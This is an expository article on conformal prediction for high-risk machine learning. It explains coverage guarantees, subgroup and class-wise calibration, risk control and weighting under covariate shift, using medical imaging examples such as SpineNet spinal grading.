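# Conformal prediction for high-risk machine learning: distribution shift, structured outputs and abstention

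## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers, or an interval when the answer is a number. The set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. The method works with any model, even an opaque or inaccurate one, and requires only that new cases resemble, in a sense defined below, some labelled cases that were not used in training. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on it, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) dates split conformal prediction, a variant that needs less computation and that most users now choose, to 2002.

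SpineNet is a neural network that uses MRI scans of the lower back to grade the narrowing of the spinal canal at each disc as normal, mild, moderate or severe. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,689 disc levels from 340 patients at a Swiss hospital. It graded 95% of the normal levels correctly, but only 12% of the mild ones, 13% of the moderate and 48% of the severe, and it labelled 85% of the mild levels normal. A surgeon who sees a disc graded "normal" therefore needs to know which other grades are possible, and how often such a list of possible grades is wrong. Conformal prediction is meant to provide both. SpineNet does output a probability for each grade, but these probabilities are not guaranteed to match the frequencies at this hospital, whose scans differ from those SpineNet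 was trained on.

### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction needs a calibration set of n labelled cases not used to train the model, and a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher when the candidate answer y fits the input x worse according to the model. For a classifier, the most common score is one minus the probability the model assigns to label y. The user then chooses a miscoverage level α, the permitted probability that the prediction set misses the true answer, and does the following.

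1. Train the model, or take an existing one, and freeze it.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score of its true label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. If k exceeds n, set the threshold to infinity.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate label and return all labels that score at or below the threshold. These form the prediction set.

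Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients, with one graded disc each, and wants α = 0.1. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.82. A grade enters the set if one minus its probability is at most 0.82, so the model must give it a probability of at least 0.18. Here are two new patients with invented probabilities.

| Grade | Easy patient: probability | Score | In the set? | Hard patient: probability | Score | In the set? |
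|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 | 0.07 | yes | 0.41 | 0.59 | yes |
| Mild | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 0.34 | 0.66 | yes |
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.99 | no | 0.19 | 0.81 | yes |
| Severe | 0.01 | 0.99 | no | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |

The easy patient gets the set {normal} and the hard patient gets {normal, mild, moderate}. With a more accurate model, the threshold might fall to 0.40, so a grade would need a probability of at least 0.60 to be included. The hard patient would then get an empty set, which the procedure allows and which counts as a miss.

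When the answer is a number, the usual score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, the distance between the true value and the model's prediction f(x). The prediction set is then the interval f(x) ± q, where q is the threshold, so there is no need to test candidate values one by one. If the 90th smallest residual among 99 patients is 6 mmHg, and the model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. Every patient gets an interval of the same width, which is unsuitable if some patients are much harder to predict than others. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise gives noisier cases wider intervals. Conformalized quantile regression instead takes the model's estimates of a lower and an upper quantile and moves both outward or inward by the same calibrated amount.

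Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in the procedure. The coverage guarantee holds whichever score the user picks, but the choice affects the size of the sets. At α = 0.05, Cina and colleagues found that a score which adds up probabilities down the model's ranking gave sets averaging 3.51 of the four grades. Another score, which uses only the rank of the true grade, put all four grades in every set, so it had 100% coverage but gave the clinician no information.

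Cases held back for calibration can't be used to train the model. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids holding cases back by adding the new case to the data with each candidate answer in turn and retraining the model each time. It uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration, but requires too much computation for most users of large neural networks.

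### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so the assumption is somewhat weaker than the usual one that data are independent and identically distributed.

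Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and let T be the score of the new patient's true grade, which nobody yet knows. Since the model is frozen, the scores inherit exchangeability from the cases. Assume for the moment that no two scores tie. If all n+1 scores stood in one sorted list, T would be equally likely to occupy any of the n+1 places. Now the prediction set contains the true grade exactly when T is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, and this happens exactly when T takes one of the first k places in the joint list. (If T comes in place k or earlier, fewer than k calibration scores lie below it; if it comes later, at least k do.) The probability of coverage is therefore

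k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1).

This is never less than 1−α, because the numerator is rounded up, and never more than 1−α + 1/(n+1), because the rounding adds less than one to the numerator. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) presents the proof in much this form and credits the upper bound to Lei and colleagues (2018).

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage is 90/100, exactly the target. With 100 cases, the threshold is the 91st smallest score and coverage is 91/101, about 90.1%. Using the 90th score instead, as the ordinary 90% quantile suggests, would give 90/101, or 89.1%. The n+1 in the formula corrects this shortfall, which matters more when the calibration set is small.

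Tied scores do not weaken the lower bound on coverage, because a label whose score equals the threshold is included in the prediction set, but they can invalidate the upper bound. The rank-based score in the SpineNet study can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the prediction set has to grow from three grades to four, which raises coverage past the 95% target to 100%. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

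This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model produces high calibration scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets large enough to reach the target coverage. The scores of the wrong labels affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the true label.

Exchangeability is easy to lose. If the calibration cases were also in the training data, the model fits them better than it will fit new patients, and the threshold comes out too low. Running two models on the calibration set and keeping the one with the smaller error also invalidates the proof, because the model was chosen for its fit to the calibration cases and not to the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this problem as an exercise. Using several discs from one spine raises a subtler problem. Cina and colleagues prevented leakage by keeping all of a patient's discs on the same side of the split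 between calibration and test data. But discs from one patient still resemble each other more than they resemble another patient's, so strictly only the patients are exchangeable, and the guarantee for a single disc is only approximate.

In their experiments, overall coverage was close to the target at each of four values of α over 1,000 random splits. Randomly splitting one pool of patients makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so this agreement confirms that the code behaves as the theorem implies. It is not evidence about coverage for patients at another hospital, or for next year's patients at the same one.

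### An average over patients

The probability in the theorem is taken over both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new patient. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. An unlucky draw of 99 calibration patients can leave a threshold that is too low for everyone who follows, a risk that a training-conditional guarantee addresses. The average over patients concerns the surgeon more directly. She can say that sets made in this way contain the true grade for 90% of patients, but not that this patient's grade has a 90% probability of being in {normal, mild, moderate}.

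Coverage for a subgroup can be much lower than coverage overall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose intervals for a drug's effect are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. The guarantee permits this if under-25s are no more than 5% of the patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a milder example in which the error rate is 5% overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women. He remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure.

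SpineNet is a real example of uneven coverage. With the basic score, the sets contained the true grade for only 87% of the moderate discs at a 95% target, and 67% at an 80% target. Cina and colleagues corrected this by computing a separate threshold for each grade, but the correction didn't remove differences between disc positions. At the lowest disc of the spine, coverage with the grade-specific thresholds was still 77% against a target of 85%.

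No method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each patient, given everything the scan shows, unless its sets are uninformative or the user makes assumptions about the data. Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, building on Lei and Wasserman. The result applies to any method that guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. If no exact input ever recurs, as is true for practical purposes of MRI scans, such a method must include each label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1−α. For four grades and α = 0.1, the average set therefore holds at least 3.6 grades. When the answer is a number, the expected length of the interval is infinite. A method that ignored the scan, returning all four grades 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, could do as well.

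Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose we take a scan x and any grade y, however implausible, and alter the population slightly so that with a tiny probability ε a patient arrives with scan x and grade y. In the altered population practically everyone with scan x has grade y. The coverage guarantee holds there too, so the method must include y at x with a probability of at least 1−α. But a sample of n patients contains one of the added cases with a probability of at most nε, so in the original population the method must include y at x with a probability of at least 1−α−nε. As ε shrinks to zero, this bound approaches 1−α, and the same argument applies to every grade.

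By the theorem, a method that guarantees coverage at every input for every distribution must give uninformative sets whenever inputs do not recur, even if the data are well behaved. This leaves few alternatives. If the input takes only a few values, each value can have its own threshold. If the relation between input and outcome is smooth, some methods approach coverage at every input as the sample grows, but the user then relies on smoothness, which a finite sample cannot fully verify.

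Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage of 1−α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at level αδ. The overall miss rate is then at most αδ, so even if every miss falls in one subgroup of share δ, that subgroup's miss rate is at most α. In the example with 99 patients, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 require 99% coverage overall, and the threshold becomes the largest calibration score. With δ = 0.05, the position k is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so every patient gets all four grades. Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better, as measured by expected interval length.

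The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every subgroup, and most subgroups are arbitrary collections of unlike patients that no one would ask about. Useful procedures exist for restricted families of groups, such as patients who are close to one another on some measure of similarity, and their efficiency depends on how rich the family is. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also lists coverage within groups or classes among the partial ways around the impossibility result. In practice, somebody has to decide in advance which groups matter and have enough calibration cases from each.

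### Where the basic recipe strains

The rank argument fails at its first step when the mix of patients changes. If harder cases become more common, the new score tends to land high in the joint list and is less likely to fall in the first k places than the argument assumes. Tibshirani and colleagues showed the effect on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. At a 90% target, split conformal intervals covered an average of 90.2% of ordinary test cases over 5,000 random splits, but only 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, which left the relation between inputs and noise unchanged. Weighting the calibration cases can correct this kind of shift when the user knows how the mix has changed. Prediction sets may grow under a shift and so alert the clinician, as Cina and colleagues suggest they will, but the theory does not guarantee it.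 The threshold stays where calibration set it, so a model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar scans will produce small sets that omit the correct answer.

Structured outputs, such as the outline of a tumour or a paragraph of text, make the last step of conformal prediction difficult because the user must score every candidate. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, each either tumour or background, has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible outlines, which is too many to list or for a clinician to read. The usual definition of an error is also unsuitable, since it counts an outline that is wrong by three pixels as a miss, just like one that omits the tumour. One response is conformal risk control, which bounds the expected size of a chosen loss. Text is harder still because many different wordings may be equally correct.

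Abstention, where the model passes some cases to a person instead of answering, changes which patients the guarantee is about. Suppose the hospital accepts SpineNet's grade only when the set contains a single grade, which happens for 40% of patients. Coverage of 90% over all patients allows misses for 10% of them, and all of those misses could fall among the 40%, in which case a quarter of the accepted grades would be wrong. This worst case need not occur, but there is some reason to expect misses to be concentrated among the accepted grades. A set containing all four grades cannot miss, so all the misses occur in smaller sets, which are the ones a clinician would be inclined to act on.

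## Choosing the guarantee and the size of the calibration set

A hospital that plans to use conformal prediction must decide which error to limit, for which patients, and whether the limit must hold only on average or for the particular calibration set it collects. These decisions determine how many labelled cases it needs. At α = 0.1, nine calibration cases are enough for a finite threshold that covers at least 90% of patients on average. To be 95% confident that its own calibration set gives at least 90% coverage, the hospital needs at least 29 cases, or at least 29 from each group if the bound must hold for each group separately.

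### Which error to limit

Counting only hits and misses suits a question with one right answer, such as the grade of a disc. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, and a list that omits one of five is better than one that omits all five. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and co-authors published in 2024, bounds the expected value of a loss the user chooses. For the X-ray, the loss could be the share of a patient's true findings that the list omits.

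The method needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never increases with λ and never exceeds some maximum B. For the X-ray model, raising λ means lowering the probability at which a finding joins the list, and B is 1. The user computes the mean loss over the n calibration cases at each λ and picks the least cautious setting at which

n/(n+1) × mean loss + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

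Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants α = 0.1. With a cut-off probability of 0.20, the list omits 9.5% of a patient's findings on average. That is below 10%, but the cut-off fails because 0.99 × 0.095 + 0.01 is 0.104, which is above α. With a cut-off of 0.15, the list omits 8.5% on average, and the cut-off passes because the sum is 0.094.

The extra term B/(n+1) accounts for the new patient. If the hospital knew the new patient's losses as well, it could pick the least cautious setting at which all n+1 losses average at most α. That choice would not depend on which of the n+1 patients was the new one, so by exchangeability the new patient's expected loss would be at most α. The hospital doesn't know the new patient's losses, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, instead. This can only make the setting more cautious, which cannot increase the loss. When the loss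 is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows at most nine misses among 99 patients, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

The result is a bound on an average, and very different patterns of error can have the same average. An expected loss of 10% could mean omitting one finding in ten from every patient's list, or omitting every finding for one patient in ten. A hospital that considers the second much worse should choose a loss that penalises it more heavily. The same rule applies to tumour outlines, where the loss is the share of tumour pixels missed.

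Some useful measures do not fall steadily as the model becomes more cautious. For example, the error rate among the cases a model answers can rise when it answers fewer, if its answers to the dropped cases were mostly correct. Conformal risk control in this form does not apply to such measures, but Learn then test, described below, does.

### An average or a high-confidence bound

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, but the hospital will draw one set and use the resulting threshold for months. Coverage with that threshold can differ from the target by an amount that depends on n, the size of the calibration set.

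For split conformal prediction, the distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known exactly. Let F(s) be the share of future patients whose true label scores at or below s, so that a fixed threshold has coverage equal to F at that threshold. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If scores have no ties, applying F to the calibration scores gives n independent numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and coverage is the k-th smallest of these. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this argument to show that coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), the marginal coverage found earlier, and its variance is about α(1−α)/(n+2). At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. The argument requires independent draws from one population, not just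 exchangeability.

The Beta distribution also gives a training-conditional guarantee. The user picks a small probability δ and raises k until, under this distribution, the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than the target coverage is at most δ. The table shows the results for a 90% target and δ = 0.05.

| Calibration cases | Ordinary threshold: standard deviation of coverage | Ordinary threshold: chance that coverage is below 85% | Position of the threshold for 95% confidence in 90% coverage | Average coverage at that position |
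|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% | none (infinite threshold) | 100% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% | 49th instead of 46th | 96.1% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% | 96th instead of 91st | 95.0% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 188th instead of 181st | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | 916th instead of 901st | 91.5% |

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to advertising conformal prediction as guaranteed for calibration sets of any size. They argue that this guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions, whereas a clinic calibrates once or rarely. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue with nine tissue types and calibrated it many times on small samples. Average coverage was above the 90% target at every size, but with ten calibration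 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

The experiment agrees closely with the theory. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. A hospital can therefore calculate this risk before it collects any labels. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that a training-conditional guarantee exists, but consider it informative only for very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic if the hospital needs one overall bound. With 100 cases, it can move the threshold from the 91st score to the 96th and be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage. The prediction sets then cover 95% of patients on average, so they are larger than sets built for 90% average coverage, by an amount that depends on the model. With fewer than 29 cases, no finite threshold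 gives this guarantee, so the criticism is right for calibration sets that small.

The crude inequalities that often accompany these results can overstate the risk of low coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues also state that the probability of coverage falling short by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). With 100 calibration cases and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, this bound is 61%, while the exact probability is about 6%. The Beta distribution gives the exact probability, so it is better for planning a calibration set, and any statistical package can compute it.

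Kladny and colleagues exempt learn then test from their objection, because it gives a high-confidence bound from the start. Angelopoulos, Bates and co-authors designed it for losses of almost any shape, including those that rise and fall as the setting changes. The user

1. lists candidate settings without looking at the calibration data;
2. takes for each one the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α;
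3. computes a p-value, which for a yes-or-no error is the probability of seeing so few calibration errors if the true rate were exactly α;
4. corrects for the number of hypotheses, and keeps the settings whose hypotheses the data reject.

With probability at least 1−δ, every remaining setting has a true risk of at most α, so the user may choose any of them, such as the one with the smallest sets. If none remain, the data do not provide enough evidence that any candidate meets this risk limit.

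With 100 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single candidate passes if it makes at most four errors, the same number that the 96th score allows. With ten candidates and the simplest correction, which divides δ by ten, each may make only two errors. Testing the candidates in a fixed order, from the most cautious onwards, and stopping at the first failure lets every test use the full δ, so the limit stays at four errors. Conformal risk control is less strict than either version because it bounds the average risk over calibration sets. The setting chosen from any one set may well have a risk above α.

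A hospital that cannot collect more labels might use full conformal prediction, which sets no cases aside for calibration. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made this practical for images by discarding unlikely labels with a fast conformal predictor, then refitting a simple classifier only for the labels that remain. The first stage uses 0.5 percentage points of the permitted miscoverage. They report that coverage varied less between calibration sets than with split conformal prediction, and that the method added about 30 milliseconds per image on a benchmark with 1,000 classes. However, no general theorem guarantees this stability. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on nearly a fraction α of large calibration sets. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well,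 but the user has to check this by experiment.

### One threshold for each class or group

None of these bounds prevents the misses from falling mostly on one kind of patient, as they did on SpineNet's moderate discs. Rare classes are especially exposed because, as *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) shows, when overall coverage is exactly on target, the rare class's shortfall equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. In the paper's data on which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier, the common class was 3.26 times as large and had 98.1% coverage against a 90% target, a surplus of 8.1 points. The predicted shortfall for the rare class was therefore about 26 points, and the measured shortfall was 25. The surplus can be as large as 10 points at a 90% target, so a class that makes up 10% of cases or less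 can have no coverage at all while overall coverage is exactly on target.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) ran a broader test, also at a 90% target, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They tried seven kinds of model on 15 public two-class datasets, three from healthcare, and repeated every configuration with ten random seeds. The table shows their averages beside the results for Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's four datasets.

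| Data | Rare class's share of cases | Its coverage, one threshold | Its coverage, class-wise thresholds | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, 1.23 |
| Blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, 1.26 |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, 1.75 |
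| Singh and colleagues, 15 datasets | 0.17% to 30% | 30.5% | 92.2% | 1.04, 1.36 |

The worst result in the benchmark was 0.8% coverage, with gradient-boosted models, for failures of truck air-pressure systems, which made up 1.7% of the records. Both papers are preprints. The coverage results of Singh and colleagues are safer to use than their claimed savings, because the coverage results fit the theory and the other evidence, while the cost figures differ between text and tables. The text and tables also differ on isotonic regression, a method of recalibrating probabilities. According to the text, it made random forests' prediction sets smaller, but in the table their average size rises from 1.22 to 1.40.

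The remedy in the class-wise column is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each group separately. If a patient's group is known in advance, as with age bands, the method computes a threshold from each group's calibration cases and uses the threshold for the new patient's group. If the groups are the classes themselves, the new patient's group is unknown, so the method compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. In both cases, the rank argument applies within each group, so each group's coverage is at least 1−α.

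Suppose 99 calibration discs consist of 60 normal, 20 mild, 12 moderate and 7 severe ones, and α = 0.1. The threshold for "normal" is the 55th smallest of 60 scores, for "mild" the 19th of 20, and for "moderate" the largest of 12. For "severe", the formula gives the 8th smallest of 7 scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and every patient's prediction set includes "severe", even when the patient's spine is healthy. If the groups were based on age instead, a group this small would affect only its own patients, who would all get all four grades.

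A group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases for a finite threshold, which is 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. Reaching this minimum doesn't make the threshold reliable, because each group's coverage follows its own Beta distribution. With 19 cases at α = 0.05, coverage averages 95% but has a 14% chance of being below 90%. For 95% confidence in 95% coverage, the group needs 59 cases. Having that confidence for all four grades at once requires 86 cases per grade if δ is divided by four. For rare grades, this means waiting a long time or searching the archive for cases. Kladny and colleagues' objection applies more strongly here than to a single overall threshold.

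The other drawback of class-wise thresholds is larger prediction sets. For toxicity in clinical trials, they raised the average set size to 1.75 out of two labels, so the method returned both "toxic" and "not toxic" for most compounds. Such large sets are appropriate given how poorly the model recognised toxic compounds, but they give a chemist little to act on.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) raises the question of whether extra labelled cases would be more useful for training the classifier than for calibrating it. Better training can help. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), a minority class's coverage under one threshold rose from 44% to 76% after the researchers augmented the training images. That was still below the 80% target, and the theory would have allowed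 a larger gap. A sensible division is to reserve enough cases of each important class to set a usable threshold and use the rest for training.

The test set must also be large enough in each class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of automatic checks on passport photographs, reports average coverage for rule-breaking photographs of 81% with one threshold and 91% with a separate threshold for each class, against a target of 90%. But each test partition had only 55 people, and the coverage estimates from individual partitions varied widely around these averages.

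### Groups that overlap

Each patient belongs to an age band, a sex and a hospital site, and Mondrian calibration can handle these overlapping groups only by splitting patients into every combination. Two sexes, four age bands and five sites make 40 cells. At α = 0.05, each cell needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite threshold, so the full set needs at least 760, and more if the cases are not spread evenly across cells.

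Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid the split by adding up contributions to the threshold, one from each group the patient belongs to. If the common part is 0.70, being over 70 adds 0.08 and attending site B adds 0.04, then a 75-year-old at site B has a threshold of 0.82. For a new patient, the method goes through each candidate answer.

1. Compute the score of the candidate and add it to the calibration scores, as if the candidate were true.
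2. Fit the contributions by quantile regression. This minimises a penalty of 1−α per unit for each score above its threshold and α per unit for each score below it.
3. Keep the candidate if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for this patient.

At the minimum of the penalty, no change to any single contribution can improve the fit, so the share of scores above the threshold must be close to α within every group, not just overall. The new patient's true score enters the fit in the same way as the calibration scores, so by exchangeability the result also holds for the new patient. With a single group containing everyone, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

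Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage within a listed group is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + m/((n+1)p), where m is the number of groups and p is the group's share of the population. With the 11 groups above, n = 2,999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a group that makes up 10% of patients has coverage between 90% and 93.7%. A randomised version has coverage of exactly 1−α. The guarantee applies only to listed groups, so coverage may still be low for women over 70 at site B, even though women, over-70s and patients at site B are each covered at the chosen rate. As in the basic theorem, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

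Gibbs and colleagues report problems with two earlier methods for overlapping groups. The approach of Barber and colleagues can be infeasible to compute and gives very wide intervals. A single quantile regression on the calibration data, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2023, can fall well short of the target coverage even with fairly large samples. Gibbs and colleagues' own method has to solve the regression again for each new patient. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses a single regression for everyone, and it allows groups defined by both inputs and outcomes, such as severe cases among older patients. Its guarantee is approximate, but the coverage error shrinks as the calibration set grows, at the best possible worst-case rate. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) extends control over overlapping groups from coverage to other losses.

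### Coverage by age, sex and skin tone

Dermatology is an obvious place to apply these methods because public image collections contain mostly light-skinned patients. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, adapted conformal prediction to skin photographs so that coverage would be equal across skin tones. Even with equal coverage, a model that recognises lesions less well on dark skin gives patients with dark skin longer lists of possible diagnoses, so the difference in list length shows where the model is weak.

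Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, looked for such differences in a classifier built on Google's Derm Foundation model, with an 80% coverage target. One dataset came mostly from white patients and the other from a hospital in Korea. Overall coverage was close to the target in both. In the first dataset, the true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the diagnosis, for both sexes and all three age bands. In the Korean data, which recorded neither age nor sex, the range was roughly 70% to 90%.

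These results are weak evidence of fairness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give no coverage figure for any age or sex group, and a top-two share measures the model's ranking more than the sets. A range of 80% to 100% could also hide a substantial gap between men and women. We can learn little about ethnicity by comparing the two datasets, since they differ in cameras, clinics and lists of diagnoses.

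In any case, there was too little data to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis within each patient group. The first dataset has about 23,000 images, of which 239 show dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. At that rate, the 1,488 calibration images would include about 15 of dermatofibroma. Dividing those among two sexes and three age bands would leave two or three images per group, but a finite threshold requires at least four, even at an 80% coverage target.

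## Correcting for a change in the mix of cases

A hospital may calibrate a model on its own patients and then offer it to a second hospital whose patients are older or sicker. If patients with the same inputs have the same chances of each outcome at both hospitals, and only the mix of inputs differs, the change is a covariate shift. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, corrects for it by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the second hospital's patients. It needs inputs from the second hospital but no outcomes. (Label shift, where outcome rates change but inputs given the outcome do not, calls for different weights.)

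### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose 80% of calibration cases come from group A, whose nonconformity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 20% come from group B, which the model predicts less well and whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is 1.0, which covers all of group A and half of group B, or 90% of cases. At the second hospital the two groups are equally common, so the same threshold covers only 75% of patients.

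The weight of a case is its likelihood ratio, which is how common its input is at the target site divided by how common it is in the calibration data. This weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B.

| Group | Share of calibration cases | Share at the target | Weight | Coverage at threshold 1.0 | Coverage at threshold 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 100% | 100% |
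| B | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 80% |
| All patients at the target | | | | 75% | 90% |

After weighting, each group has half of the total weight, which matches its share of cases at the second hospital. The threshold rises to 1.6, which covers all of group A and 80% of group B, so coverage at the second hospital returns to 90%.

With a finite calibration set, the user proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the score Sᵢ and the weight w(xᵢ) of each calibration case.
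2. Compute the weight w(x) of the new case, and enter it in the list with a score of infinity.
3. Take as the threshold the smallest calibration score t at which the cases scoring t or less hold a share of at least 1−α of the total weight, with the new case's weight included in the total. If no score qualifies, set the threshold to infinity.
4. Return every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

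In symbols, the threshold is the smallest t for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over cases with Sᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1−α) × [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

When every weight is 1, this rule reduces to the ordinary one with its n+1. A constant factor in the weights cancels, so the user only needs to know the ratio up to a constant factor.

In an example with 100 calibration cases, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, the weights add up to 100. A new patient from group B adds 2.5, so the cases at or below the threshold must have a total weight of at least 92.25, which is 90% of 102.5. All the group A cases fall below the threshold and contribute 50. The other 42.25 must come from group B, which requires 17 of its 20 cases. The threshold is therefore the 17th smallest group B score, about 1.62 on average. If the user left out the new patient's weight, the threshold would be the 16th smallest score, and average coverage at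 the target would be about 88%.

The new case's weight matters more when it is large. If a third group makes up 1% of the calibration data and 12% of the target population, each of its patients has a weight of 12, which is more than a tenth of the total weight of about 112. No finite threshold can then cover 90% of the total weight, so the method returns every possible answer for those patients. The calibration data contain only about one case from the group, which gives little basis for narrowing the answers.

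The guarantee is again an average over patients, and in the example only 80% of group B is covered. If the hospital can name the groups and has enough cases from each, separate thresholds are better. Thresholds of 0.9 for group A and 1.8 for group B cover 90% of each group, so overall coverage is 90% whatever the mix, without weights. Weighting is more useful when the two sites differ gradually across many measurements and the patients do not divide into a few groups.

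### Why the weights restore coverage

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the new patient is equally likely to occupy any place in the joint list of scores. This is false under a covariate shift, but the probability of each place can still be calculated.

We have one calibration patient and one new patient, and we learn that one belongs to group A and the other to group B, but not which is which. Before we learned this, the chance that the new patient was from B and the calibration patient from A was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of the reverse was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The odds are therefore four to one that the group B patient is the new one, which is also the ratio of the two weights, 2.5 to 0.625.

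The same reasoning applies to n+1 patients. If patient i is the new one, the joint probability density of the data is the density that all n+1 patients would have in the calibration population, multiplied by w(xᵢ). Only the last factor depends on which patient is new. Given the unordered list, patient i is therefore the new one with probability

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)].

The new patient's true score behaves like a draw from the n+1 scores with these probabilities. By the definition of a quantile, the score falls at or below the weighted 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α.

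The hospital does not know the true score, so it uses infinity instead. If the true score is above the weighted quantile, this replacement does not change the quantile. If the true score is at or below the quantile, the replacement can raise the quantile but cannot lower it. The replacement therefore never turns a hit into a miss.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this argument weighted exchangeability. It requires the joint density to factor as w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁), where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every weight function equals 1. Under covariate shift, the weight function is 1 for each calibration case and w for the new case.

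Unlike the unweighted proof, the weighted proof gives no useful upper bound on coverage without further conditions on the weights. If a single case holds a large share of the total weight, coverage can be well above the target.

The proof also assumes that every kind of input in the target population can occur in the calibration data. If group B were absent from the calibration population, its likelihood ratio would be infinite, and reweighting group A could not supply group B's missing scores.

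### What the weights cost

Weighted cases carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones, because a few of them dominate. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

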